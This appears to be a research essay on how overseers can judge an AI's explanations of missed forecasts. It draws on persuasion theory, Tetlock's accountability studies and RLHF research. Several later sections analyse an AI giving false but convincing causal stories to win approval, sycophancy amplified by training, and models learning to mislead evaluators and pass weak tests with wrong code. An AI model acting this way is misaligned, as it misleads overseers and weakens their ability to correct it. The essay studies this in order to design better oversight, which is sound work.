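When luck plays a large part, the true explanation spreads its probability over many possible outcomes, only one of which happens. Any particular sequence of five fair coin tosses has a probability of 1/32, and any sequence of ten has a probability of 1/1,024. An invented explanation of why the observed sequence was bound to happen gives it a probability of 1, so it fits better than the true one. But the true explanation of this morning's sunrise already made it almost certain, so no other explanation can fit much better.

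The true reading of the entrepreneur's record has a fit of 1/60, so a rival reading can make some values of θ up to 60 times as likely as they were at first. If the investor would accept any reading, the persuader could put all the probability on the top sixtieth of θ's range, and the investor would put the probability of success at 99%.

More data can make this worse. In Schwartzstein and Sunderam's simulations of coin tosses, longer records helped the persuader by giving them more places to start counting. They also calculate that a popular way of finding patterns in share prices, applied to Amazon's shares in January 2019, fitted the data four times better than a random walk, but the analyst had chosen the key price levels after seeing the prices.

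### The warm sea again

Schwartzstein and Sunderam do not discuss missed forecasts, but their rule is easy to apply to the concert. The chance explanation gives the rain a probability of 20%. Suppose the AI claims instead that the warm sea made heavy rain 90% likely. That story fits the outcome 4.5 times better, so an overseer who looks only at fit will accept it. The same problem can arise after any miss, because any story that makes the outcome more likely than not will fit better than the chance explanation.

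The overseer can correct for this by asking how plausible each explanation was before the rain. Suppose the story had a prior probability of 0.1 and chance had 0.9. Multiplying each prior by the fit gives 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for the story and 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 for chance, so chance wins by 2 to 1. Here is how three overseers would forecast the next similar day:

| How the overseer weighs the explanations | Weight on the story after the rain | Next forecast of rain |
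|---|---|---|
| Adopts the best fit | 100% | 90% |
| Gives both equal priors and averages | 82% | 77% |
| Gives the story a prior of 0.1 and averages | 33% | 43% |

If 20% was right, the first overseer's correction worsens the expected Brier score on such days from 0.16 to 0.65. The third overseer's forecast also rises a lot because of a story that is probably false, so it matters whether 0.1 was a reasonable prior.

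A prior of 0.1 is too generous for an explanation chosen after the rain. An overseer who was 90% sure that the forecast was sound has only 10% to divide among all the errors the AI could have made, such as misjudging the sea or the wind, or confusing two units. If there were ten equally likely errors, the warm-sea explanation would get 1%, and chance would be 20 times as probable (0.18 to 0.009). If all ten errors fit the rain equally well, together they would still be only half as probable as chance. The overseer can therefore reasonably suspect that the AI made some error without believing that it made this one. Evidence from before the rain, such as logs showing that the AI never read the sea temperatures, would justify a higher prior.

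The story's fit of 0.9 also assumes that the sea was warm. If the overseer doesn't know whether it was, and the sea is that warm on one day in ten, the fit is much lower. With a 90% chance of heavy rain on warm days and a 10% chance on others, the rain has a probability of 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18 under the story, slightly less than under chance. Once the AI produces a genuine temperature reading showing that the sea was warm, the fit rises to 0.9. A persuasive false story is therefore likely to contain true facts, and an overseer who only checks those facts won't discover that the story is false.

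Burkovskaya and Starkov (2026), in *Causal Persuasion*, identify another disadvantage of arguing that something had no particular cause. In their theory, the persuader chooses which variables to reveal. Suppose people with MBAs earn more only because able and sociable people tend both to take MBAs and to earn well. A business school can make the degree look effective by revealing just one more variable, job experience. Experience is unrelated to having an MBA, but the two are correlated among people with the same pay. Someone who knows of only these three variables would conclude from that pattern that the degree raises pay. An employer who wants to show that the degree doesn't raise pay has to reveal every common cause, because omitting sociability would leave some of the correlation between MBAs and pay unexplained.

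Similarly, an AI can explain a missed forecast by naming one cause, but to attribute the miss to chance, it has to persuade the overseer that it overlooked nothing important. The parallel is loose, though, because the theory concerns lasting relations between variables, not single events.

### What rival persuaders do

In Schwartzstein and Sunderam's theory, competition between persuaders does not favour the truth. Suppose one persuader wants the investor to be optimistic about the entrepreneur, another wants the investor to be pessimistic, and the investor will consider any reading. If the first proposes a reading that leads to a prediction of 80%, the second can win with one that fits better and changes the investor's mind less. The only reading that nobody can beat has a fit of 1, meaning that the five results were bound to happen however good the entrepreneur was. If so, the record contains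 no information about the entrepreneur, and an investor who accepts this reading goes back to the original 50%, although the correct prediction was 57%.

This result depends on the investor being open to every reading. When Schwartzstein and Sunderam allowed only readings that ignore the earliest results, competition moved beliefs towards 50% but not all the way there. The result is also a reason for caution about debate between AI systems, which likewise has two persuaders and a listener.

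If an honest adviser states the true reading, the persuader can still push the investor to 99%. The adviser could limit the persuader to 76% by inventing a reading that leads to the correct 57% and fits 29 times better than the true one. In this theory, giving people a false reason may therefore be the best way to make their beliefs accurate.

An honest AI could face the same temptation after a miss. It could say that it might or might not have rained, which has a fit of 0.2. Or it could say that the storm was bound to reach the site, but that no instrument could have shown this in advance. This second explanation has a fit of 1, excuses the AI just as well, and may even be true if the atmosphere is deterministic. But if only one in five of the possible starting states led to rain, the claim that the atmosphere was in one of those states has a prior of 0.2. An overseer who multiplies prior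 by fit gets 0.2 for both explanations, while one who looks only at fit will find the second far more convincing.

### An experiment with financial advice

In *Narrative Persuasion*, Barron and Fries (2024) tested the theory on people they recruited online. In each round, an adviser and an investor saw whether a fictional company had succeeded or failed in each of the past ten years. Both knew that the company had changed its chief executive once, and that its chance of success had been constant before the change and constant after it. The adviser sent the investor an account that gave the year of the change and the success rates before and after it. The investor then estimated the present rate and had a better chance of a bonus if the estimate was accurate.

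A third of the advisers also earned more when the estimate was accurate. Another third earned more when it was high, and the rest when it was low. Investors knew this but didn't know which kind of adviser they had. Only the present rate affected anyone's bonus, so the other two parts of the account served to support the advisers' claims about it. Advisers who wanted a high estimate tended to exaggerate the present rate and understate the earlier one, which kept the whole account close to the record.

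The advisers knew the true process in one version and knew no more than the investors in another. Each version had 180 advisers and 180 investors. Investors' estimates moved towards the advisers' goals in both, so advisers didn't need inside knowledge to persuade them.

Barron and Fries then had investors choose between an account from a human adviser and one from a computer. When the computer's account gave the true process, investors chose the human's account 49% of the time. This is about what chance would produce, so investors seem to have been unable to recognise the truth rather than to have preferred a false account. A third of the human advisers were also trying to help the investors.

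Better evidence on fit comes from rounds in which the computer always gave the true present rate, with a supporting story that either fitted the record as well as possible or was random. Compared with a random story, a well-fitting one made investors 7.8 percentage points less likely to choose the human's account. Barron and Fries scored each account's fit from 0 to 1, with 1 for the best possible fit to that record. They estimate that adding 0.1 to an account's score made investors about 3.2 percentage points more likely to choose it. Fit therefore mattered, but investors did not follow it as strictly as the theory assumes. Advisers responded to competition roughly as predicted. When the computer's score was 0.1 higher, they raised their own by about 0.03 and made slightly less biased claims.

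Another comparison tested whether the supporting story helped at all by showing some investors the full account and others only the claimed present rate. On average, the story made no difference. The worst-fitting stories left investors about 3 points further from the adviser's claim than no story did, while the best-fitting ones brought them less than 1 point closer. These estimates are imprecise, but they suggest that a poorly fitting story hurts a claim more than a well-fitting one helps it.

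Barron and Fries also tested three ways to protect investors from advisers with a conflict of interest. Without protection, investors' estimates were off by 15.3 points on average.

| Change | Effect on the average error, in points |
|---|---|
| Investors knew their adviser's incentives | −0.7 |
| Investors wrote their own account first | +0.5 |
| Advisers could not see the company's record | −0.1 |

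None of these effects was statistically significant. With 90 investors in each condition, the experiment could have missed an improvement of a point or two, but not one that removed most of the error.

Knowing the incentives made investors more sceptical, but about 30% of the accounts from advisers with a conflict of interest were true. Disclosure reduced the error by about 1.6 points when the adviser lied, but seems to have increased it by about 2.4 points when the adviser told the truth. That increase could be due to chance. An overseer who knows that an AI is rewarded for approval might distrust its true explanations as well as its false ones.

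The experiment supports the claim that people find an explanation more persuasive when it fits the record better, and that advisers exploit this. It does not show that people prefer a causal explanation to chance after a missed forecast, because every explanation described a change in the company and none attributed the record to luck.

### Persuaders who have to speak first

An AI that explains a missed forecast already knows the outcome, so it doesn't risk telling a story that fits the outcome badly. The persuaders studied in *Tailored Stories* (Aina, 2024) must offer their interpretations before the facts are known, which is a serious constraint if they can offer only one. For example, a story that gives rain a probability of 0.9 gives a dry day only 0.1, so it would have fit badly if an AI had told it on the morning of the concert and the day had stayed dry.

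Persuaders who can offer several stories in advance have much more freedom. In Aina's main example, a politician gives voters two stories before an election. In the first, the election is fair and the count is correct 99% of the time. In the second, the election is rigged against him, so the count would show him winning 1% of the time if he had truly won and 50% of the time if he had truly lost.

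Suppose a voter thinks he has a 70% chance of truly winning. If the count names him the winner, the fair story fits better, and he becomes more than 99% sure that he won. If the count names his opponent, the rigged story fits better, because that result has a probability of 0.84 under the rigged story and 0.30 under the fair one, and he becomes 82% sure that he won. His confidence rises whatever the count shows, which could not happen if he used the same story throughout.

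There is a limit to this. When there are two possible results, a story with a fit of *p* for one has a fit of 1 − *p* for the other. The story prepared for the second result must fit that result at least as well as the first story does, so the fits of the two stories, each for its own result, must add up to at least 1. Stories that lead to extreme conclusions fit badly, and a pair of them may not reach this total. But if the listener starts out thinking two possibilities are equally likely, no conclusion can more than double the probability of either. Each story can then have a fit of at least one half, so the persuader can lead the listener to any conclusion.

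Aina also finds that committing in advance doesn't put the persuader at a disadvantage if the listener already has a reading of their own. Each story has to fit at least as well as that reading whenever the persuader tells it. The fits of the listener's reading add up to 1 across all possible results, so the fits of stories that match or beat it add up to at least 1, which meets the other limit.

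Asking for explanations in advance therefore helps an overseer little if the AI can give one for each outcome, such as a warm sea in case it rains and dry upper air in case it doesn't. The overseer would have to insist on a single explanation that covers both outcomes. Barron and Fries's third protection came close to this, since advisers had to send one explanation without seeing the record. Aina notes that these advisers were less able to move investors towards the advisers' own goals, yet investors' average error hardly changed. However, the advisers knew the true process, so they could guess roughly what the record looked like.

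### Changing the assumptions

The basic theory assumes that listeners have no prior over explanations. Schwartzstein and Sunderam suggest an alternative in which listeners give each reading a background weight once they hear it, like the 0.1 and 0.9 in the rain example. These listeners still consider only the readings that someone proposes, but they can treat far-fetched ones with suspicion. Aina shows that a persuader who speaks first can lead listeners who adopt the best fit to every set of beliefs that listeners with such priors could be led to, so the best-fit rule is a kind of worst case. This case may not be rare. Burkovskaya and Starkov cite a 2026 experiment by Aina and Schneider in which many people relied only on the best-fitting reading.

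Schwartzstein and Sunderam also consider listeners who average the readings, giving more weight to those that fit better. The investor would then give the persuader's reading five times the weight of the true one and predict success with a probability of 76% instead of 80%. Averaging doesn't always protect people, because a reading that fits worse than their own can now influence them. In another version, listeners demand a wider margin of fit from persuaders with a conflict of interest. They then respond less to all evidence, including evidence that the persuader reads correctly. Something similar happened when Barron and Fries disclosed the advisers' incentives.

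All of these versions keep the assumption that listeners ignore the persuader's freedom to choose a reading after seeing the facts. Suppose an AI can look through 20 independent factors after a miss, and each is unusual on one day in ten whether or not it matters. The chance that at least one is unusual is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. Even if a real error always came with an unusual factor, finding one would favour error over chance by only 1/0.88, or 1.14 to 1. If the AI had named the sea beforehand as the one factor to check, an unusually warm sea would favour error by 10 to 1. An overseer who sees only the final story can't tell whether the AI named the factor beforehand or found it by searching after the miss.

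New data can expose a story that someone fitted to old data. The business writer Jim Collins chose 11 companies that had far outperformed the stock market for 15 years, and his book *Good to Great* explains what made them special. Schwartzstein and Sunderam compare two explanations of the companies' returns. One is that the companies improved lastingly at the start of those 15 years, and the other is that their average return never changed and the rest was ordinary luck. Over the companies' 30-year record, the improvement fitted eight times better than the unchanged average, but when Schwartzstein and Sunderam added nearly 20 more years, it fitted 25% worse. This test works only if the persuader can't revise the story. Collins later wrote *How the Mighty Fall*. In Schwartzstein and Sunderam's analysis, persuaders who can revise their interpretations as data arrive still benefit from persuasion.

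An overseer could test the warm-sea story the same way, by treating its 90% chance of rain and the original 20% as rival forecasts for similar days. If it rained on one of the next five such days, the results would favour the original forecast by about 910 to 1.

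## What has been learned from holding human forecasters accountable

For decades, human experts have excused missed forecasts by blaming chance, as an AI might. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent almost 20 years collecting forecasts from specialists in politics and economics and recording how they reacted when the forecasts failed. His research team later tested whether people forecast better when evaluators judge their accuracy or their reasoning.

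### How experts defended failed forecasts

In *Expert Political judgment*, Jason Collins summarizes Tetlock's 2005 book on the project. The experts typically had a doctorate and about 12 years' experience. They divided ten points among three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election, according to how likely they thought each was. They did barely better than someone who gave every outcome a one-third chance.

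In *Theory-Driven Reasoning about Plausible Pasts and Probable Futures in World Politics*, Tetlock examined what experts said once real events had confirmed or contradicted their forecasts. Experts who had been wrong often defended the thinking behind the forecast. Here are four of their defences, applied to an imaginary expert who was confident that a ruling party would lose an election, which it then won:

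| Defence | What the expert might say | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| It almost happened | The party won by half a percentage point | Close polls before the vote |
| The timing was off | The party will be out within two years | An earlier forecast with a later deadline |
| An outside shock intervened | A border clash rallied voters to the government | A forecast, made in advance, of what would happen without a clash |
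| Politics is unpredictable | Nobody can forecast elections | Cautious forecasts of other elections, including those the expert got right |

Any of these defences can be true. In *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (2011), Tetlock and Mellers accept that an outside shock can make a sound analysis look wrong and a far-fetched theory look right. They also cite a thought experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who asked how different the twentieth century would have been if the fertilised eggs that became Stalin, Hitler and Mao had been female. But the last defence, that nobody can forecast elections, is hard to reconcile with having been 95% sure of this one.

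Tetlock found that experts questioned the evidence and appealed to luck more after failures than after successes. Some of that difference is reasonable, because a forecaster who gives an event a 90% chance needs little luck to be right. But elections are just as unpredictable when the expert picks the winner. If one expert gave the winner a 55% chance and another gave 45%, luck played a similar part in the first being right and the second being wrong, and both should say so.

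This is the strongest reason to distrust chance explanations. If forecasters blame luck after almost every miss, the overseer learns very little when they do. Suppose they blame luck for 90% of the misses that luck caused and 60% of those that a mistake caused. In the earlier example, the overseer was 75% sure after the rain that the 20% forecast had been sound, odds of 3 to 1. If the forecaster then blames luck, the odds rise only to 4.5 to 1. If the forecaster admits a mistake, they fall to 3 to 4. The admission is much more informative because forecasters rarely make it when they did nothing wrong.

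The experts also changed their minds too little. Tetlock compared how far they moved after a surprise with how far they should have moved under Bayes' rule, given the odds they had stated beforehand. Collins reports that experts who drew on many ideas (Tetlock called them foxes) moved about 59% of the prescribed amount. Those who explained everything with one big idea (hedgehogs) moved 19%, and in some exercises they moved the wrong way. Suppose an expert is 80% sure of a theory, then sees an outcome that was four times as likely under a rival theory. Under Bayes' rule, the expert's confidence should fall to 50%. A typical fox would stop at about 62% and a typical hedgehog at about 74%.

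### Judging the reasoning or the result

As Friedman notes in *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), people usually tell bad judgement from bad luck by scoring many judgements together. An organisation that has few comparable forecasts, or can't wait for the outcomes, may prefer to look at how its forecasters think.

Process accountability means judging forecasters on how they reasoned, regardless of the outcome, while outcome accountability means judging them only on accuracy. Tetlock and Mellers set out the case for each in a chapter on American intelligence agencies, whose official standards in 2007 emphasised process. The standards required analysts to describe the reliability of their sources, separate evidence from assumptions, express uncertainty and consider alternatives. They also called for accurate judgements, with the caveat that accuracy is sometimes hard to establish.

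The main argument for process accountability is that forecasters can't control luck. Analysts who fear being punished for one bad miss may copy the consensus, since an agency can't fire everyone, or cling to a failing forecast and insist that only the timing is off. People can also manipulate outcome measures. The food company H. J. Heinz gave division managers bonuses only when earnings rose from the year before, and managers produced steady growth by changing when they shipped goods and by paying for services before receiving them. Forecasters could similarly raise their scores by answering more easy questions or by persuading someone to reclassify a miss as almost right.

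Tetlock and Mellers also point out that accountability can change which mistakes forecasters make without making them any better at forecasting. Suppose an overseer complains about unexpected rain but rarely about unexpected sunshine, and in effect counts the squared error three times on rainy days. If the true chance of rain is *p* and the AI states *q*, the expected penalty is

3*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*²

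which is smallest when *q* = 3*p*/(1 + 2*p*). For a true chance of 20%, the best forecast to state is 43%. The AI has learned nothing about the weather, but it gets fewer complaints. A related defence on their list of objections to accuracy scores is that the forecaster "made the right mistake" by overstating a danger because missing it would have been worse. An overseer can avoid that argument by asking for an honest probability and weighing the costs separately.

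Defenders of outcome accountability worry that process rules turn into rituals. They fear that analysts will spend their time convincing superiors that they are rigorous, that reviewers who think alike will approve each other's work, and that anyone who disagrees with the accepted method will look careless. Outcome accountability gives dissenters some protection if they have a good record of accuracy, and it leaves people free to find methods that the rules don't mention.

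In laboratory experiments, process accountability usually leads to better judgment than outcome accountability. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) reviews experiments in which people who expected to explain their reasoning gave better-calibrated probabilities, searched for information more thoroughly and were less inclined to keep investing in a failing project. Outcome accountability did better in a few cases, such as tasks that call for an overall impression rather than step-by-step analysis. In one experiment, it made people less likely to follow a rule the experimenters had given them, which Patil and colleagues see as evidence that outcome accountability can push people to look for better strategies. In a task with a lot of luck, however, even the best rule often fails, and dropping it after each failure would be a mistake.

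Patil and colleagues doubt that the laboratory results apply to real organisations, because participants in most of the experiments didn't know what their evaluators considered good reasoning. Their safest response was therefore to think hard and consider several sides. Employees usually know what their managers approve of, so they can satisfy their managers by following the accepted method, even if it is a bad one. Most of the experiments also lasted a single session and used tasks in which luck mattered little.

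Hybrid accountability systems judge both reasoning and results. Some banks, for example, limit the risks traders may take and reward them for profits made within those limits. A trader who makes a large profit by breaking the limits can still lose their job.

### The 2014–15 tournament experiment

Welton Chang, Tetlock, Mellers and others compared these systems over ten months in the final season of the American intelligence tournament. The experiment had 1,850 participants, mostly American men with university degrees, who worked either alone or in teams of 13. The 137 questions included whether Russia would annex more Ukrainian territory before 2015 and whether the World Health Organization would report Ebola in an EU country by June. Participants could update their probabilities and written justifications until a question closed.

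The experimenters randomly assigned people to outcome, process or hybrid accountability. These three groups first took a 90-minute online course on how to use base rates, look for information, update forecasts and review past mistakes. The outcome group then received accuracy scores whenever a question closed. The process group received monthly scores for how they made their forecasts, and the experimenters promised them that bad luck on a question would not lower those scores. The hybrid group received both kinds of score, weighted equally.

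The process score ran from 0 to 100. Half of it came from four kinds of behaviour:

- how many forecasts the person made per question
- how many links each justification contained
- how often the person clicked on news stories on the site
- how many justifications the person wrote

The experimenters chose these four behaviours because they had best predicted accuracy in the tournament's first three years. The experimenters told forecasters roughly how the scoring worked, but not which behaviours counted.

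For the other half, about 11 trained forecasters rated each justification from 1 to 5 for how useful it was and how well it applied the course. They weren't competing with the writers and couldn't see the writers' names or probabilities, which kept the writers' reputations out of the ratings. But Karvetski and colleagues found that usefulness ratings in this tournament barely predicted which forecasts would be accurate.

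To measure accuracy, the experimenters averaged all the forecasts in each group every day and scored the averages. Their Brier scores run from 0 to 2, so someone who answers 50% to every yes-or-no question gets 0.50. The last column gives the share of readings after which the reader changed their own forecast:

| Group | Brier score of pooled forecasts | Readings that changed a forecast |
|---|---|---|
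| Outcome | .28 | 8.2% |
| Hybrid | .30 | 9.9% |
| Process | .33 | 10.6% |
| No accountability | .41 | not measured |

The process group's pooled forecasts were significantly worse than those of either other accountable group. The figure for people without accountability is much harder to interpret. The experimenters recruited these people through press coverage instead of randomly assigning them from the same pool as the others. They also set fewer entry requirements for them and gave them no training or feedback. Lack of training probably doesn't explain the gap, because a separate comparison of trained and untrained forecasters under outcome accountability found almost equal scores (.28 and .27). But different kinds of people may have joined, so the experiment is only weak evidence of how much accountability helps in general.

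Individual forecasters in the process and outcome groups were about equally accurate on early questions, but the outcome group was more accurate on later ones. The experimenters had expected process accountability to hold people back later, but they had also expected it to help at first, because guidelines protect beginners from common errors. The hybrid group was about as accurate as the outcome group throughout. In the pooled forecasts, the outcome group's lead also grew between the opening and closing of each question, most clearly when the experimenters measured error without squaring it.

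The gap between the process and outcome groups was smaller for individuals than for the pooled forecasts, about 0.018 compared with 0.05. Averaging helps most when people make different mistakes, so the process forecasters may have made more similar mistakes, as critics of process rules would expect. The experimenters didn't test this, and the two figures come from different kinds of analysis, so the comparison is only weak evidence for it.

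The process group's worse accuracy is surprising because the guidelines seem to have been good. In all three groups, people who said they used the guidelines more often were more accurate, and the process group had the strongest incentive to use them. One possible reason is that a habit can accompany accuracy without causing it. Someone who reads widely will include more links in a justification, but adding links doesn't improve a forecast. Deliberate padding can't be the whole explanation, since the forecasters didn't know that links counted. The process group may also have spent time on justifications that the outcome group spent on forecasts, or given less attention to its misses. The experimenters suggest that forecasters learned from outcomes some of what the guidelines left out.

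They also acknowledge that they tested only one version of each system. Better guidelines or more detailed feedback might have closed the gap. The tournament was also a good place to learn from outcomes, because it had well over a hundred questions with clear answers, and they closed throughout the season. An organisation that makes three forecasts a year couldn't expect the same benefit.

Forecasters held accountable for their process wrote more persuasive explanations than those held accountable for outcomes. When readers changed their forecasts after reading a justification, the change improved accuracy 85% of the time, whichever group had written it. A thousand readings of the process group's justifications would therefore lead to about 90 improved forecasts, compared with about 70 for the outcome group. Some of these improvements would probably have happened anyway, since forecasts tend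 to improve as a deadline approaches and news comes in. But the process group's greater persuasiveness doesn't seem to have made readers less accurate.

Rewarding explanations therefore made forecasts less accurate in this experiment, but it helped other people learn. On the scale used for the concert, the difference between the outcome and process groups is about 0.025, more than half of the 0.04 that an AI would lose by saying 40% when the right figure was 20%. The hybrid group lost less accuracy and kept most of the extra persuasiveness. An organisation that needs its staff to understand a subject might accept the lower accuracy, but one that only wants a number has little reason to.

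The forecasters wrote all of these justifications before the events happened. Nobody scored them on how they explained a miss, so the experiment doesn't show whether rewarding such explanations would lead forecasters to give more false causes or to blame luck more often. Raters who knew the outcomes might also have been easier to mislead.

### Predictions about the past

One way to hold people accountable for explanations of past events is to make them predict evidence they haven't seen. Gill, Trachtenberg and colleagues, including Tetlock (2025), recommend this to historians in *Predicting the Past* and call it retrodiction. They argue that historians often make such predictions without noticing. For example, at least one historian concluded that Britain's First World War debts to the United States had effectively ceased to matter by 1940. That conclusion implied a prediction about what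 unexamined documents would show, and later archival work contradicted it by showing that the debts caused diplomatic tension for decades.

Gill and colleagues suggest that historians publish specific predictions, with a level of confidence for each, before they visit an archive or before a government releases its files. They also propose tournaments in which organisers would collect recently released documents, give participants some background, and ask them to predict the documents' contents and explain why. The organisers would then score the answers, much as Tetlock scored forecasts. This is still a proposal, so there are no results showing whether people who do well in such tournaments also give better explanations. Some predictions can never be tested, because the records were destroyed or nobody wrote anything down.

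An overseer could use the same method after a miss. Suppose an AI gave a coup a 10% chance, the coup happened, and the AI says that it underrated the anger of unpaid soldiers. The overseer asks what unreleased records should contain if this is true. If records of late payments had a 90% chance of appearing under this explanation and a 50% chance otherwise, finding them would favour the explanation by only 1.8 to 1. The AI might instead predict that the plotters complained about pay in their own messages. If such complaints had a 60% chance of appearing under the explanation and a 5% chance otherwise, finding them would favour it by 12 to 1.

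An overseer can also draw predictions of this kind from chance explanations. If the AI says that 10% was the right figure, about 10% of the other events it gave a 10% chance should have happened, including those whose outcomes it hasn't seen. If it overlooked soldiers' pay, coups should have been more common than it forecast in other countries where armies went unpaid. The overseer can check both predictions against past cases without waiting years for new coups.

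It is hard to find evidence that an AI hasn't already had access to. A historian knows which archives are still closed, but an LLM's training data may include accounts of the event, or the LLM may find the answer with a search tool. The overseer would have to hold back some records, or use ones that became public after the AI was trained, and block the AI's access to them until it had made its prediction.

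### Which lessons apply to AI

Some of the arguments about accountability depend on human motives, which Tetlock and Mellers describe with a simple model from economics. A worker's output is *y* = *a* + *e*, where *a* is effort and *e* is luck. Pay is *w* = *s* + *by*, where *s* is a fixed salary and *b* is the bonus for each unit of output. The worker's benefit is *w* − *c*(*a*), where *c*(*a*) is the unpleasantness of the effort. With a bonus rate of 0.5, bad luck that lowers output by 10 lowers pay by 5. Most people dislike that risk, so the more luck there is, the more they prefer a fixed salary. In this model, a fixed salary corresponds to process accountability.

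An AI doesn't have to earn a living, and developers usually train it to maximise its average reward. One unlucky day hardly affects that average, and over thousands of days like the concert's, the honest forecast still scores best. Luck makes training slower and less precise, but developers can partly fix this by using more forecasts. People in the tournament had 137 questions in ten months, whereas an AI can practise on many thousands. The argument that scoring by outcomes is unfair or demoralising therefore mostly doesn't apply to AI. The statistical problem remains, because an evaluator can still draw the wrong conclusion from a single miss, or from hundreds that all depend on one election.

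The assumption about effort doesn't fully apply to AI forecasters either. Nothing suggests that an AI dislikes research and needs a bonus to do it. But research takes computing time, and a developer who penalises long answers or computationally heavy searches introduces something that works like *c*(*a*).

Tetlock's experts had an obvious reason to defend themselves because they had careers and public positions to protect. An AI might produce the same defences without that motive, because LLMs learn from human writing, which contains many of them. If overseers then reward the defences that sound best, their approval could have much the same effect as a concern for reputation. Both points are inferences from how developers build and train these systems.

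How people react to an evaluator is also a poor guide to how an LLM will react. Patil and colleagues note that small changes in wording can turn a friendly request for reasons into a demand. They add that process accountability may have done well in experiments partly because an interview about one's reasoning conveys respect, and perhaps because it reduced stress. Wording can change an LLM's answer too, but there is no reason to expect it to do so in the same way.

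The criticism of the laboratory experiments probably applies to AI. Process accountability worked best when people didn't know what their evaluators wanted. An AI trained on approval is more like an employee who knows the manager's tastes, because each round of training makes it more likely to give the kinds of explanation overseers prefer. The tournament's process forecasters received monthly scores but never learned which four behaviours counted. Training could reinforce such behaviours in an AI without anyone revealing them to it, and over far more rounds of scoring. Rewarding an AI for its explanations could therefore reduce accuracy more than process accountability did in the tournament, though no one seems to have measured this.

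## What an AI learns when convincing explanations are rewarded

Suppose overseers approve causal stories 70% of the time and chance explanations 40% of the time, whether or not the explanations are true. If their approval is the AI's reward, the AI does best by giving a causal story after every miss. If they always approve chance explanations instead, it does best by always blaming chance. Either way, an explanation gets the same reward whatever caused the miss, so training gives the AI no reason to identify the true cause.

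### When honesty pays

For honesty to pay after a miss that was due to chance, overseers have to approve the chance explanation more often than a false story. After a real error, they have to approve the true cause more often than the chance explanation. Here are four groups of overseers, with invented approval rates:

| Overseers | Chance miss: chance explanation | Chance miss: false story | Real error: chance explanation | Real error: true cause | What pays best |
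|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefer stories | 40% | 70% | 40% | 70% | Always telling a story |
| Always accept chance | 100% | 70% | 100% | 70% | Always blaming chance |
| Check a little | 50% | 60% | 40% | 70% | Always telling a story |
| Check a little, with 20 points added for chance | 70% | 60% | 60% | 70% | Telling the truth |

Making the overseers who prefer stories more lenient or stricter in general doesn't help, because the gap stays the same. If they approved every explanation 20 points more often, they would still approve stories 30 points more often than chance explanations. Giving chance explanations a bonus doesn't help either, because the overseers would still favour the same kind of explanation after every miss. They would favour stories if the bonus were less than 30 points and chance if it were larger.

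A bonus can help only if approval already depends partly on the truth. After a chance miss, let *a* be the approval rate for the chance explanation and *b* the rate for a false story. After a real error, let *c* be the rate for the chance explanation and *d* the rate for the true cause. Honesty pays if *a* > *b* and *d* > *c*. Adding these inequalities and rearranging gives

(*a* − *c*) + (*d* − *b*) > 0.

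The first bracket is how much more often overseers approve a chance explanation when it is true than when it is false, and the second is the same difference for stories. A bonus for chance explanations raises *a* and *c* equally, so it changes neither bracket. If overseers ignore the truth, the brackets total zero, and no bonus can make honesty earn more reward than dishonesty. The total is 20 points for overseers who check a little, and any bonus between 10 and 30 points is then enough to make honesty earn more.

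The AI also has to work out why it missed, and often it can only estimate this. Suppose the overseers who check a little add 12 points for chance explanations instead of 20, and the AI is 75% sure that a miss was due to chance. The chance explanation has an expected approval rate of 0.75 × 62% + 0.25 × 52% = 59.5%. A story has 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 70% = 62.5%, so the AI does better with the story, although it is probably false. With this bonus, the AI would have to be more than 90% sure that chance was responsible for the chance explanation to have the higher expected approval rate.

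When a missed forecast was due to a real error, overseers also have to approve more of an explanation that gives the true cause than of any that gives a false one. If the AI confused two units of measurement but overseers prefer an explanation that blames a warm sea, it will learn to blame the sea, and nobody will fix the bug.

### How training enlarges a preference

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how a bias in the reward changes a model's behaviour. In their idealised version, training multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(β*r*), where *r* is the answer's reward and β is how strongly training pushes towards high rewards. It then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

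Suppose an AI starts by telling stories after half of its chance misses, and the reward is 0.7 for telling a story and 0.4 for attributing the miss to chance. If β is 10, training multiplies the odds of a story by e^(10 × 0.3), or about 20, and the AI ends up telling stories 95% of the time. Only the difference of 0.3 matters, so rewards of 0.9 and 0.6 would have the same effect.

Shapira and colleagues also point out that under strong training, a few very highly rewarded answers can matter more than the average. Suppose overseers approve every chance explanation 50% of the time, one story in 20 gets 90% approval, and the other stories get 40%. Stories then average 42.5% approval, and with β at 1 their share of answers falls slightly, from 50% to 48%. With β at 10, their share rises to 75%, because training strongly favors the few stories with 90% approval. Overseers who reject most false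 stories may therefore still teach an AI to tell the ones they don't catch.

The research was mainly about sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's false belief. Shapira and colleagues took many questions in which the user suggested something false, and had public reward models score 64 answers to each that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. Choosing the highest-scoring of many answers made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the rest.

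An overseer who asks "What went wrong?" suggests that the AI made a mistake, which may be false. An AI that has learned to go along with its users might then name a mistake even if it didn't make one. Nobody seems to have tested this on missed forecasts, but a more neutral question, such as "Was 20% the right figure?", would at least avoid suggesting a mistake.

### More convincing, but not more correct

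Early evidence that approval can reward the wrong thing came from Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small language models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. People then had three minutes to judge each answer or ten minutes to judge each program. Training raised their approval by between 6.0 and 14.3 percentage points but barely improved correctness. People also approved more of the wrong answers:

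| Task | Reward used in training | Wrong answers approved before | Wrong answers approved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Predicted judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions | Predicted preferences of chatbot users | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | Passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained models invented more convincing evidence, contradicted themselves less, and made subtler errors about causes. They also wrote wrong programs that passed the tests people used to check them. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the models became more accurate and their wrong answers misled people far less. So the flawed reward seems to have caused the problem, rather than training in general.

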